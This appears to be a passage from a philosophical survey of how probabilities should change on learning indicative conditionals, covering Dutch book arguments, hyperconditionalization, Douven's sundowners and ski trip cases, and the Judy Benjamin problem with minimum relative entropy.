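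Ciardelli and Ommundsen reply with an example in which a friend guesses, "If it landed low, it landed on 2", and you leave the room together. The probability that your friend was right is 1/3, but given that the die landed even, it is surely 1. Both answers are about what your friend said, and if that was one proposition, the cap of 2/3 applies to it. A contextualist has to say that an assumption you make later, in private, changes what your friend had already said. Ciardelli and Ommundsen admit that this objection is not conclusive, but it does make the contextualist's position harder to defend.

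### A set of bets that loses for sure

Someone who follows these intuitions appears to lose money. McNamara and Zhang describe a bookmaker who offers her three bets. She buys the first and sells the second before she knows anything about the roll. The bookmaker offers her the third only if she learns that the die landed even.

| Her bet | Even, C true | Even, C false | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, for $11, a bet that pays $25 if E | +14 | +14 | −11 |
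| Sells, for $10, a bet that pays $30 if E∧C | −20 | +10 | +10 |
| After learning E, buys for $25 a bet that pays $30 if C | +5 | −25 | no bet |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should like all three prices. The first bet is worth $12.50 to her. The second is worth at most $10 if she thinks E∧C is no more probable than C. The third is worth $30 because by then she is certain of C. If she instead prices the bet on E∧C above $10, the bookmaker sells it to her at that price and buys a $30 bet on C from her for $10. Whenever she wins the bet on E∧C, she has to pay out on the bet on C, so she loses again.

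McNamara and Zhang reply that the table relies on the assumption that she might lose the third bet. Before the roll is announced, she can be asked whether she will win that bet if the bookmaker offers it. The bookmaker offers it only if the die landed even, so she is being asked whether, if the die landed even, then if it landed low, it landed on 2. She is certain of this conditional, so in her view the $25 loss in the middle column cannot happen. Replacing that loss with a $5 gain gives the column a profit of $29, and the bets no longer guarantee a loss.

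Their target is an assumption in Lewis's version of the Dutch book argument. Lewis treats a plan to take a bet once some evidence arrives as equivalent to a pair of bets made now. Here the plan to buy the third bet would be equivalent to buying a $30 bet on E∧C and selling a $25 bet on E at the same price. She thinks the plan a good one and the pair a bad one, which Lewis would call holding two opinions about a single transaction. McNamara and Zhang say that they are different transactions for her, and that she should value the plan as a bet on E→C that is void unless E is true. From this they derive a rule they call conditional conditionalization. On learning E, she should set

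Q(X) = P(E→X|E) = P(E∧(E→X))/P(E).

When X is a plain fact, E∧(E→X) has the same probability as E∧X on most theories, and the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. When X is C, she is already certain of E→C, so the ratio is P(E)/P(E) = 1, which matches intuition. They also prove that someone who values plans in this way, and whose beliefs at any one time are not open to a Dutch book, avoids a Dutch book over time if and only if she follows the rule.

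The $29 profit is doubtful, however. To collect it, she must keep $10 on the second bet because C is false and win $5 on the third because C is true, but both bets are about the same roll. Suppose the die landed on 4. If the bookmaker counts C as true, she pays out on the second bet and loses $1 overall (14 − 20 + 5 = −1). If the bookmaker counts C as false, she loses the third bet and again loses $1 overall (14 + 10 − 25 = −1). Her certainty that she would win does not settle the bet in her favour. The theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes the disputed way of valuing plans.

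The profit would be real if, as contextualists hold, C expressed one proposition when she sold the second bet and another when she bought the third. Fusco (2022), in *Dutch-booking indicative conditionals*, similarly concludes that Goldstein and Santorio's update rule is open to a Dutch book if the conditional keeps a fixed meaning, but not on a contextualist theory.

A better defence, and I think the natural one for a suppositionalist, is to ask what happens to a bet on "if low, 2" when the die lands high.

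 Zhang (2024), in *On the Dutch Book Method for Conditionals*, shows that whether beliefs are open to a Dutch book depends on how the parties settle such bets. Suppose that a $1 bet on A→B pays $1 if A and B are both true and nothing if A is true and B false, and that if A is false the buyer gets back the bet's fair price, c. Then c has to satisfy

c = P(A∧B) + P(¬A)·c,

which makes c equal to P(B|A). Before the news about the die, c = 1/6 + c/2, so c is 1/3. After it, c = 1/3 + 2c/3, so c is 1. The same way of settling bets supports both of the judgements that conditioning could not reconcile.

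It also breaks up the bookmaker's scheme. If the die lands on 4 or 6, the conditional has not been tested, so the parties call off the second and third bets and she keeps the $14 from the first. No other set of bets would work either, because every bet now depends only on how the die landed, and her beliefs about that change by conditioning. Unlike McNamara and Zhang's defence, this one gives a definite payment for every face of the die. But it requires that a bet on a conditional is not a bet on the truth of anything, which suppositionalists already believe. Zhang concludes, more permissively, that different ways of settling bets support different and possibly incompatible judgements about conditionals.

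### Goldstein and Santorio's update rule

Goldstein and Santorio keep the meaning of the conditional fixed and replace conditioning. They argue that conditioning causes the same problem for other words, such as "must". Anyone certain that a house is empty should be certain that it must be empty. If belief in the "must" sentence changed by conditioning, the claim that the house must be empty would have to be at least as probable as the claim that it is empty. But a burglar who has watched a silent house for hours can be confident that it is empty and still have little confidence that it must be.

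Their rule works on sequences of worlds, which they call paths. The first world in a path represents how things are, and the later ones are fallbacks, in order. A plain fact is true at a path if it is true in the first world, while A→B is true if B is true in the earliest world on the path where A is true. The probability of a path is the probability of its first world, times the probability of its second world given that the first is ruled out, and so on. For example, if a loaded die can land only on 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, path 1-2-3 gets 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

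Now you learn that the die did not land on 1. The new rule, which they call hyperconditionalization, has two steps:

1. Delete the excluded worlds from every path, wherever they occur.
2. Give each shortened path the total probability of the paths that it came from.

| Path | Before | After conditioning | Shortened path under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2-3 |
| 1-3-2 | 1/6 | 0 | 3-2 |
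| 2-1-3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2-3 |
| 2-3-1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 2-3 |
| 3-1-2 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 3-2 |
| 3-2-1 | 1/15 | 2/15 | 3-2 |

Path 2-3 ends up with probability 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/12 = 2/3, and path 3-2 with the remaining 1/3. The conditional "If it landed on 1 or 3, it landed on 3" starts at 1/4. Once you have ruled out 1, you should be certain of it. The new rule gives this result because 3 is the only one of the two numbers left on any path. Conditioning gives the conditional only 1/2, because it keeps path 2-1-3, where the excluded world 1 is still the fallback.

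In the original case, the rule deletes 1, 3 and 5 from every path. The only low number left is 2, so "if low, 2" becomes certain. Conditioning on the same paths would give it a probability of 5/9.

Goldstein and Santorio prove that conditioning your beliefs about worlds in the ordinary way and then rebuilding the paths gives the same result, so beliefs about plain facts change as Bayesians have always said. Ciardelli and Ommundsen accept the rule as a way to calculate how a supposition affects conditionals, but see no need for a new theory of how belief changes. The two accounts differ more over compound sentences, because Goldstein and Santorio's probabilities obey the standard axioms at any one time, while Ciardelli and Ommundsen doubt that the probabilities of conditionals do.

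The rule also applies when what is learned is a conditional. Updating on A→B deletes the worlds where A is true and B is false, just as updating on A⊃B would. For example, a person might learn that if the fair die landed low, it landed on 2. She then deletes 1 and 3 and keeps 2, 4, 5 and 6 as equally likely. Her probability that the die landed low falls from 1/2 to 1/4, even though she has learned only which number it landed on if it landed low.

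## Conditioning on the material conditional

The simplest way to learn "if A, then B" is to condition on the material conditional, setting Q(X) = P(X|A⊃B) for every X. You give probability 0 to the case in which A is true and B is false, and rescale the other probabilities. The person who ruled out 1 and 3 on the fair die did this by following Goldstein and Santorio's rule. Some theories that give conditionals a third truth value lead to the same update.

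The rule suits only strict conditionals, which require Q(B|A) = 1. Many everyday conditionals are weaker, even though they don't state a probability. *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019) gives the example "if you smoke, you'll get lung cancer", which hearers typically take to mean that smoking greatly raises the risk. A speaker who means the strict version can add "definitely".

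Eva and colleagues argue that conditioning on the material conditional is the only rational update for strict conditionals. Suppose you trust the speaker completely and so come to have Q(B|A) = 1. Provided Q(A) > 0, this holds exactly when Q(A∧¬B) = 0, which is equivalent to Q(A⊃B) = 1. You have therefore become certain of an ordinary proposition to which you had already given a probability, and the Dutch book and accuracy arguments for conditioning apply to it as they would to any other.

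McNamara asks why learning an indicative conditional should be like learning a material one, when almost everyone agrees that the two differ in meaning. This difference doesn't undermine the argument, because its premise is only that the hearer ends up with Q(B|A) = 1, not that "if" means ⊃. A suppositionalist can accept that premise too.

Conditioning requires rigidity as well as certainty, but the argument establishes only certainty. It shows that the hearer has learned at least A⊃B, and leaves open whether she has learned anything more.

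### Why the antecedent always becomes less likely

Once you have ruled out A∧¬B, A can be true only together with B. Its new probability is therefore

Q(A) = P(A∧B) / P(A⊃B) = P(A)·P(B|A) / (P(A)·P(B|A) + P(¬A)).

The denominator adds up the two ways for A⊃B to be true, which are A∧B and ¬A. Subtracting Q(A) from P(A) gives the size of the change:

P(A) − Q(A) = P(A)·P(¬A)·P(¬B|A) / (P(A)·P(B|A) + P(¬A)).

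Nothing on the right-hand side can be negative, so A never becomes more likely. It becomes less likely unless you were already certain whether A is true or certain of B given A. Karl Popper and David Miller published this result in 1983 in a paper on induction.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the ratio of P(A) to P(¬A). Conditioning on A⊃B multiplies the odds of A by P(B|A). With the die, "low" started at even odds and the probability of 2 given low was 1/3, so the odds fell to 1 to 3, which is a probability of 1/4. The less you expected B given A, the more the odds of A fall. Since B entails A⊃B, the new probability of the consequent, B, is P(B)/P(A⊃B), which is higher than P(B) unless B was impossible or you already knew A⊃B.

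Many philosophers find it implausible that every strict conditional should count against its antecedent. Eva and colleagues reply that we should expect this, because learning the conditional eliminates some of the ways for A to be true and none of the ways for it to be false. They add that A has become a more informative claim, since anyone who accepts it must now also accept B, and more informative claims are less likely to be true.

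In some cases the antecedent's probability clearly should fall. Suppose that a butler, a gardener and a cook are equally likely to have committed a murder, and that a detective who has just confirmed the cook's alibi tells you, "If the butler didn't do it, the gardener did." The probability that the butler didn't do it should fall from 2/3 to 1/2, because two equally likely suspects remain, and the rule gives 1/2. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, considers a problem with the same three-way structure and also judges this kind of update superior to leaving the antecedent's probability alone, but with the reservation that it can violate reflection, a principle that ties your present beliefs to those you expect to have later.

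### Sundowners, a ski trip and a driving test

Igor Douven and his co-authors describe three stories in which a hearer learns a conditional. The probability of the antecedent should stay the same in one story, rise in another, and fall in the third.

The first story comes from Douven and Romeijn's *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have sundowners (drinks at sunset) at the Westcliff hotel tomorrow. Sarah thinks it may rain, but expects they could still enjoy the view from inside. Marian checks with the hotel and learns that if it rains, a wedding party will take over the inside area. She tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners at the Westcliff." Sarah should now rule out having sundowners there if it rains, but she has no reason to change her mind about the weather.

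Suppose Sarah starts with a probability of 0.3 for rain and 0.9 for sundowners given rain, and is sure of sundowners if it stays dry.

| | Before | After conditioning on the material conditional | Intuitive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, sundowners | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain, no sundowners | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| No rain | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The rule cuts the chance of rain from 30% to about 4%. Sarah's confidence that she will have her drinks falls only from 97% to 96%, even though Marian has told her that the wet-weather plan is lost. The more confident she had been of getting a table inside if it rained, the further the rule cuts the chance of rain. Had she been 99% sure of the table, that chance would have dropped to 0.4%.

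The ski trip story comes from Douven and Richard Dietz. Harry sees his friend Sue buying a ski outfit, which surprises him because he didn't know of any plans for a ski trip. He knows that she recently took an important exam and thinks it unlikely that she passed. Then he meets Tom, who says that if Sue passed, her father will take her skiing. Harry remembers the outfit and now thinks it more likely that she passed. By the Popper–Miller result, conditioning on the material conditional cannot raise the probability of its antecedent, whatever Harry believed before.

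In the driving test story, Betty thinks her neighbours' son Kevin is about as likely as not to have passed his test. She notices that his parents have started digging up their garden. Her mother then tells her, "If Kevin passed the driving test, his parents will throw a garden party." Betty doubts they would hold a party in a dug-up garden, so she becomes less confident that Kevin passed.

Here the rule at least moves the probability in the right direction. If the digging had already reduced the probability of a party given a pass to 0.1, the probability of a pass falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. But if Betty had seen nothing in the garden and thought a party as likely as not if Kevin passed, her mother's remark would still have lowered the probability of a pass to 1/3. Intuitively, though, the remark is evidence against a pass only because of the state of the garden.

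Another case from Douven and Romeijn concerns the consequent. Someone has shot a jeweller, and someone, possibly a different person, has stolen a gold watch from the shop. Kate thinks that Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her, "If Henry robbed the jeweller, then he also shot him." Kate becomes more confident that Henry is not the robber, and her opinion about whether he shot the jeweller stays the same. The rule also lowers the probability that Henry is the robber, but it must raise the probability that he shot the jeweller. If Kate's initial probability that Henry was the robber is 0.4, and her probability that he shot the jeweller is 0.1 if he was the robber and 0.02 if he wasn't, the rule raises her overall probability that he shot the jeweller from about 5% to about 8%.

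In *Learning, Conditionals, Causation*, Günther (2018) treats Douven's three stories as benchmarks for any account of learning conditionals, and counts conditioning on the material conditional among the accounts that fail them.

### What else the hearer learned

Eva and colleagues accept Douven's intuitions about sundowners and the ski trip but still defend the rule. They argue that in both stories the hearer learns something besides the conditional, and that conditioning on everything she learned gives the intuitive answer. Bayesians have independent grounds for requiring this, because conditioning on only part of one's evidence is always a mistake.

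In the ski trip story, the additional fact is that Sue bought a ski outfit. Eva and colleagues let Harry condition on both this fact and the material conditional. They assume that the exam result is relevant to whether Sue bought the outfit only through the trip, and that she would be very unlikely to have bought it if no trip were planned. The probability that she passed then goes up overall, provided Harry already thought her father was more likely to take her skiing if she passed than if she failed.

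This example shows where the increase comes from. Suppose Harry initially thinks Sue passed the exam with probability 0.2, and that she would buy an outfit with probability 0.8 if there is a trip and 0.01 if there is not. In one version, he already connects the trip with the exam, and gives the trip a probability of 0.3 if she passed and 0.05 if she failed. In the other, he sees no connection and gives the trip a probability of 0.1 either way.

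| Probability that Sue passed | Harry already connects trip and exam | Harry sees no connection |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After he sees the outfit | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| After he also conditions on the material conditional | 0.55 | 0.18 |

In the first version, the outfit produces the whole increase in probability, and Tom's remark slightly reverses it. Eva and colleagues acknowledge that the increase occurs "in spite of the learning of the conditional". They also point out that Harry ends up with the same beliefs whichever of the two facts he conditions on first. But this doesn't fit the story, in which Harry sees the outfit, is merely puzzled by it, and thinks of the exam only when Tom connects the two. The second version matches this sequence better, and there the rule gives the wrong answer.

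The sundowners story is harder for the defence because Sarah seems to learn nothing except the conditional. Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah trusts Marian, so she assumes that Marian has a reason for what she said and infers that something will stop them from sitting inside. Eva and colleagues call this a "disabler", D. They assume that Sarah already knows that rain and D together would rule out sundowners, and that she regards D and rain as independent, since bookings at a hotel don't affect the weather.

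To keep the earlier numbers, suppose D has probability 0.1 and the sisters have sundowners in every case except when it rains and D is true.

| | Before | After conditioning on the material conditional | After conditioning on D as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, D (no sundowners) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Rain, no D | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| No rain, D | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| No rain, no D | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0 |

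With D added, the chance of rain is back at 0.30, as it should be in the story. Stopping at the material conditional, as in the middle column, would be odd because Sarah would be certain that they can't have sundowners if it rains, yet only 14% confident that anything prevents them from sitting inside. Nearly all of her confidence in the conditional would come from expecting a dry day.

The same treatment handles the ski trip example better than Eva and colleagues' does. Suppose Harry infers from Tom's remark that Sue's father promised her a trip if she passed, and suppose such a promise is independent of how she did. If the promise makes a trip certain given a pass and leaves its probability at 0.1 given a fail, the outfit and the promise together raise the probability of a pass from 0.2 to about 0.69. If Harry had previously thought such a promise very unlikely, the outfit alone would barely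 have changed his probability for a pass, so the increase comes when Tom speaks, as it does in the story.

### Whether the material conditional still does any work

These repairs work, but they don't need the material conditional. Given what Sarah already knows, D implies that if it rains there will be no sundowners. Conditioning on D deletes the two rows of the table in which D is false, including the row that conditioning on the material conditional would delete. So she could skip the middle column, condition on D alone and reach the same beliefs. Her probability for rain stays at 0.30 only because D is independent of rain. Harry's case is the same, since a reliable promise already rules out a pass without a trip.

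Marian's sentence lets Sarah work out that D is true. A rule for learning conditionals ought to explain how she does this, and "condition on A⊃B" does not. Eva and colleagues explain it by distinguishing what a sentence literally means from what a competent listener infers when someone says it. On their account, the literal content is the material conditional, and Marian also conveys that some obstacle exists. They note that it would be strange to distinguish between telling someone "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners" and telling her that if it rains, something will prevent them.

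That closeness causes a difficulty, because they word D as a claim about what will happen "in the event of rain", which is another conditional. If D is also a material conditional, it is true whenever the day is dry, so it is not independent of rain, and conditioning on it again makes rain less likely. D therefore has to be a plain fact about the hotel. Eva and colleagues suggest identifying it with the wedding booking, on the simplifying assumption that Sarah is certain nothing else could keep her and Marian out. But Marian didn't mention a wedding, so Sarah has to supply a suitable fact, or a range of them, from what she knows about hotels.

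The wording of a conditional also doesn't determine which fact the hearer should update on. That depends on how the speaker came to know the conditional. Suppose Sarah has the same probabilities as before, but the evening is over and she spent it elsewhere. A friend tells her, "If it rained last night, the Westcliff didn't serve sundowners." The friend knows nothing about a wedding, but has checked the hotel's complete list of rainy evenings on which it served drinks inside, and last night is not on it. If Sarah knows that this is the friend's source, she should conclude that it probably didn't rain, because the hotel would very likely have served drinks inside if it had. Here the chance of rain does fall to 0.04. The friend's evidence directly excludes only rain with sundowners, just as the detective's evidence excluded the cook. Marian used nearly the same conditional, but her evidence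 concerned an arrangement at the hotel.

Douven and Romeijn grant that a defender of the material conditional can appeal to extra information of this kind. The hearer might learn, for example, that the antecedent is evidence for the consequent. Learning A⊃B alone may lower the probability of A, while learning it together with a further proposition may leave that probability unchanged or raise it. The two sides therefore disagree less about the arithmetic than about whether the extra proposition can be identified before one knows which answer it has to produce.

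The defence has a partial reply. Eva and colleagues treat D and rain as independent because, in the story, each can stop the drinks, neither influences the other, and nothing obvious influences both. This causal structure is a reason to expect independence that doesn't rely on the intuition about Sarah. But the reply then depends on her causal knowledge, and the rule needs an account of how a hearer uses that knowledge.

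Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, criticises this style of defence more generally, arguing that conditioning can be the wrong response to learning a disjunction. The argument is relevant here because A⊃B is the disjunction "not-A or B". Suppose that Al and Betty each toss a fair coin and you learn that at least one landed heads. If a sign tells you only that they didn't both land tails, the probability that both landed heads is 1/3, which is what conditioning on the disjunction gives. But if you watch one coin land heads, without being able to tell whose it is, while a curtain hides the other, the probability that both landed heads is 1/2, because the hidden coin is still as likely as not to be heads. In both cases you become certain that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads, but in the second you also learn something about how the disjunction is true.

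A Bayesian can say that in the second case you learned more than the disjunction. Yablo calls such explanations just-so stories, because someone who already knows the right answer can almost always find an extra proposition that produces it, whereas a rule we are meant to follow should guide us beforehand. This objection is weaker against D than against Yablo's examples, because D is short and Sarah would naturally think of it, while his examples would require a long description of exactly what you saw and how.

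Yablo replaces conditioning with a method based on the facts that would make the disjunction true. You ask which of these facts the learning event may have shown you, work out what you should believe in each case, and average the results, weighted by how likely each case is. If you learn only the disjunction itself, the result agrees with ordinary conditioning. Yablo does not apply this method to conditionals, but the diagnosis also applies to Sarah, whose mistake in the middle column was to treat the disjunction "no rain or no sundowners" as true mainly because of dry weather.

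The remedy is harder to apply here. That disjunction is true if it stays dry or if there are no sundowners, but Marian has observed neither. If Marian had learned that there would be no sundowners, Sarah should become certain of rain, since given Sarah's probabilities only rain could prevent them. Marian instead learned that the inside area was booked, which guarantees the disjunction without showing which half of it is true. Sarah still has to include D, or something like it.

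Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2022) argue in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* that ordinary Bayesian revision can handle all three of Douven's stories if the hearer also considers why the speaker chose those words. A cooperative speaker who can assert something stronger than a conditional will do so. If Marian had discovered that tomorrow would be dry, she would have told Sarah that instead of what happens if it rains. Marian's use of the conditional therefore gives Sarah a reason not to assign a probability of 96% to a dry day.

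The dispute also affects conditionals that are not strict. Bas van Fraassen found that a different rule, minimising relative entropy, made the antecedent of such a conditional less likely. He defended this result by pointing to the strict case, where he took it for granted that the antecedent would become less likely. Douven and Romeijn reply that the sundowners story removes this defence, because it shows that this can't be taken for granted even when the conditional is strict.

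## The Judy Benjamin problem and minimum relative entropy

Conditioning on the material conditional cannot handle a conditional that leaves room for exceptions, such as "if A, then probably B". Van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981) supplied the standard test case, adapted from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her patrol belong to the Blue Army and are lost during war games. The area is divided into Red and Blue territory, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four quadrants a probability of 1/4. She reaches her own headquarters by radio, and before the radio goes dead, the duty officer says he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

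Let R be the proposition that Judy is in Red territory and H the proposition that she is in a Headquarters Company area. What probability should she now assign to being in Blue territory?

Most people answer that it is still 1/2. Van Fraassen informally asked many seminar and conference audiences, and they overwhelmingly gave this answer, according to Grove and Halpern's *Probability Update* (1997). On this view, R∧H rises to 3/8, R∧¬H falls to 1/8, and each Blue quadrant stays at 1/4.

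### Three desiderata

McNamara breaks the intuitive answer down into three requirements on Judy's new beliefs:

1. Q(H|R) = 3/4.
2. Q(X|R∧H) = P(X|R∧H) for every X, and the same holds given R∧¬H and given ¬R.
3. Q(R) = 1/2.

The first is the content of the message. The second is a rigidity condition. Judy has learned how to divide her probability for Red between its two areas, but nothing about what either area is like, so if she thought the Red Headquarters area was swampy, she should still think so. This condition also keeps the two Blue quadrants equally likely. The third reflects the thought that the officer told her nothing about whether she is in Red territory.

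Once the first two are in place, the dispute is about the one remaining number, Q(R). If Q(R) is x, then R∧H has probability 3x/4, R∧¬H has x/4, and Blue has 1 − x. Adams conditioning sets x to 1/2 by keeping the probability of the antecedent fixed as a matter of principle.

Jon Williamson objected that listing Q(R) = 1/2 as a desideratum begs the question. According to McCutcheon, Douven and Romeijn replied that one cannot beg a question just by registering an intuition. That seems right, but it also means that the third requirement is only as strong as the intuition behind it, and a good argument can outweigh it.

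### Why Jeffrey conditioning on the material conditional fails

Conditioning on R⊃H would make H certain given R, which is more than the officer said. Jeffrey conditioning can avoid this by giving R⊃H a new probability below 1. The obvious choice is 3/4, the number in the message, but this changes nothing because R⊃H is false in only one of the four quadrants and so already has that probability. Q(H|R) stays at 1/2.

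A message of even odds causes the opposite problem. It should not change Judy's beliefs, since she already thinks the two Red areas are equally likely. Yet lowering the probability of R⊃H to 1/2 doubles the probability of R∧¬H to 1/2 and shrinks the other three quadrants to 1/6 each, so Judy would become 2/3 confident that she is in Red territory.

She could instead choose the probability for R⊃H that makes Q(H|R) equal 3/4. That probability is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for R∧¬H and 0.3 for each of the other quadrants, so Blue rises to 0.6. However, the officer could have conveyed the same odds by saying that if she is in Red territory, the probability is 1/4 that she is in the Second Company area. The relevant material conditional would then be R⊃¬H, which is false only in R∧H. For Q(H|R) to equal 3/4 in this case, R∧H must rise to 1/2 while the other quadrants fall to 1/6 each, so Blue drops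 to 1/3. Judy's probability for Blue would therefore rise or fall depending on how the officer worded the same odds.

### The smallest change that fits the message

A more general approach is to look for the smallest change of belief that accommodates what one has learned. Relative entropy is a measure of how large a change is. To calculate it, one takes a partition and adds up, over its cells,

Q(cell) · ln( Q(cell) / P(cell) ),

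where ln is the natural logarithm. The sum is 0 if Q and P agree on every cell and positive otherwise. The rule of minimum relative entropy, which van Fraassen calls Infomin, is to adopt the function with the lowest relative entropy among all those that satisfy the constraint imposed by experience.

Much of the rule's appeal is that it handles many kinds of constraint in the same way. The constraint may be that a proposition is certain, that the cells of a partition have specified probabilities, that a conditional probability or an odds ratio has some value, or that some quantity has a given expected value.

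The rule also agrees with Jeffrey conditioning and ordinary conditioning where they apply. Relative entropy is always the sum of two parts. The first is the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities of the cells. The second is the relative entropy within each cell, weighted by the cell's new probability. If experience fixes the probabilities of the cells, the first part is fixed, and keeping the old conditional probabilities within each cell reduces the second to zero. This is Jeffrey conditioning, which becomes ordinary conditioning when one cell gets probability 1.

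Van Fraassen further argued that if relative entropy correctly measures information, then minimising it amounts to not jumping to conclusions that the evidence doesn't warrant. He identified that assumption as the weak point, because the arguments for this measure start from abstract requirements that not everyone finds modest. It therefore made sense to test the rule on a simple constraint that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey conditioning covers, and see whether the result was believable.

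### The calculation

The message concerns only three cells, R∧H, R∧¬H and Blue. Within each of them the rule changes nothing, so it meets the second desideratum, and the first is the constraint itself. To find x, split the relative entropy again, this time into a part about whether Judy is in Red territory and a part about where in Red territory she is:

x·ln(x/0.5) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/0.5) + x·d,

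where d = 0.75·ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25·ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.131.

The number d is the relative entropy between her new and old beliefs about H given R. The first two terms measure how far she changes her probability of being in Red territory, and their sum has its minimum, zero, when x is 1/2. The last term decreases with x, because a change in her beliefs about where she is within Red territory counts for less when she thinks she is less likely to be there. Lowering x slightly from 1/2 adds almost nothing to the first two terms and reduces the third by more, so the minimum of the whole expression must lie below 1/2.

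Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(x/(1 − x)) + d = 0. The odds of Red are therefore e^(−d), or about 0.877 to 1, which makes x about 0.467.

| | Before | Intuitive answer | Minimum relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R∧H | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.351 |
| R∧¬H | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Blue | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.0654 | 0.0633 |

The difference is small, but its direction is odd. The officer said he didn't know whether she was in Red territory and told her only what would be true if she was, yet this has made her more confident that she is in Blue territory.

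The same derivation works for any conditional and any starting probabilities. When a person learns a new value for Q(B|A), minimum relative entropy divides the odds of A by e^d, where d is the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities of B and ¬B given A. Since d is zero when the new value equals the old one and positive otherwise, any change in the value lowers the probability of A, unless the person was already certain whether A is true.

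For a strict conditional, d is ln(1/P(B|A)), so the rule multiplies the odds of A by P(B|A). Conditioning on the material conditional gives the same result, as Eva and colleagues note. The effect that Popper and Miller found for strict conditionals thus extends, in a weaker form, to all non-strict ones.

| Reported probability of H given R | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.533 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 |
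| 3/4 | 0.533 |
| 7/8 | 0.578 |
| 0.99 | 0.654 |
| 1 | 0.667 |

Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area was leading Judy into wishful thinking. That explanation doesn't quite fit the top row of the table, where she becomes just as hopeful when she hears that she is probably not in that area.

### A change of mind that Judy can foresee

The table also contains the most serious objection to the rule. Grove and Halpern suppose Judy knows that headquarters is about to give her some odds other than even, but doesn't know which. Under the rule, every such message will raise her probability for Blue, so they ask whether she should raise it before the message arrives.

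Suppose Judy knows that the officer will report odds of either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3. Before the report, she will sell a bet for 50 cents that pays a dollar if she is in Blue territory. After either report, she will value the bet at about 53 cents and be willing to buy it back at that price, so she is certain to lose about 3 cents. McCutcheon calls this a violation of reflection, which here requires her present probability to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Her present probability is 1/2, but both later probabilities are above 1/2, so their average must be too. McCutcheon traces the objection to Teddy Seidenfeld in 1986.

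A defender of minimum relative entropy can look for another message that would have lowered her probability for Blue. The officer said he didn't know whether she was in Red territory, which implies that he hadn't ruled out Blue. If he would have told her that he had ruled it out, that message would have lowered her probability for Blue to zero, and this might balance the increases from other messages.

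McCutcheon argues that it doesn't. His proof assumes that headquarters is no more likely to rule out a large area than a small one when Judy is in neither. If headquarters has ruled out at least one of the three areas, Judy ends up with 0 for Blue if it has ruled out Blue, 1 if it has ruled out both Red areas, and 2/3 if it has ruled out just one Red area. Given the assumption, these average at least 1/2. If headquarters has ruled out nothing, the rule never puts Blue below 1/2 and usually puts it above, so the overall average is more than 1/2, which is too high. The assumption could fail if headquarters were especially good at ruling out Blue, but nothing in the story suggests that it is.

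Judy could instead condition on a fuller description of her situation, one that includes everything headquarters might have said. Grove and Halpern do this and get 1/2. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) credit Seidenfeld with a proof that no such description makes conditioning agree with minimum relative entropy in Judy's case. They strengthen this result by showing that even in much simpler situations, the two agree in essentially only trivial cases.

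Some philosophers do not accept that Judy must have probabilities for what other people might believe or report. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, try to do without them. They introduce the notion of a "deceptive" updating method, which they argue no coherent person can use. They also argue that minimising information is deceptive in a wide class of cases.

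### The limiting case of certainty

The first defence of the rule appeared in a note that van Fraassen added while his paper was in press. Peter Williams, whose 1980 article had argued for the rule, pointed out to him that if the reported probability is 1, Judy becomes sure that she is not in the Red Second Company area. This is an ordinary proposition, so she can condition on it, which raises the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 2/3, just as minimum relative entropy does. If 2/3 is the right answer at certainty, anyone who keeps Blue at 1/2 for every lower reported probability has to explain why Judy's belief should jump when 0.999 becomes 1.

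Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986), in *A problem for relative information minimizers, continued*, turned this observation into the principle that whenever the message amounts to ruling out one of the Red areas, an update rule must give the same answer as conditioning on that fact. According to Grove and Halpern, van Fraassen took this to refute the intuitive answer.

Douven and Romeijn's sundowners story weakens the defence, because in it learning a strict conditional doesn't change the probability of the antecedent. But Sarah's knowledge of hotels and weather explained why it shouldn't, and Judy has no comparable knowledge about Red territory. McCutcheon shows that if Judy keeps the antecedent's probability fixed anyway, her answer depends on how the officer words the message. Suppose he says, "If you are in Red territory, the odds are 0 to 1 that you are in the Second Company area."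 Keeping the antecedent fixed leaves Blue at 1/2. Suppose instead he says, "If you aren't in the Red Headquarters area, the odds are 0 to 1 that you are in the Red Second Company area." The antecedent is now ¬(R∧H), which has probability 3/4. Keeping that fixed while ruling out the Second Company area raises Blue to 3/4. Yet both messages exclude the same quadrant, and McCutcheon describes ways of reporting under which the officer would send either one in exactly the same circumstances. So the intuitive answer can't be right for every strict message of this form.

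This is a problem for the third desideratum, but it supports minimum relative entropy less than it seems to. The principle fixes only the end points, and many rules match them. Jeffrey conditioning on R⊃H, with the weight chosen to fit the message, also gives 1/2 for even odds and 2/3 for certainty, but 0.6 where minimum relative entropy gives 0.533.

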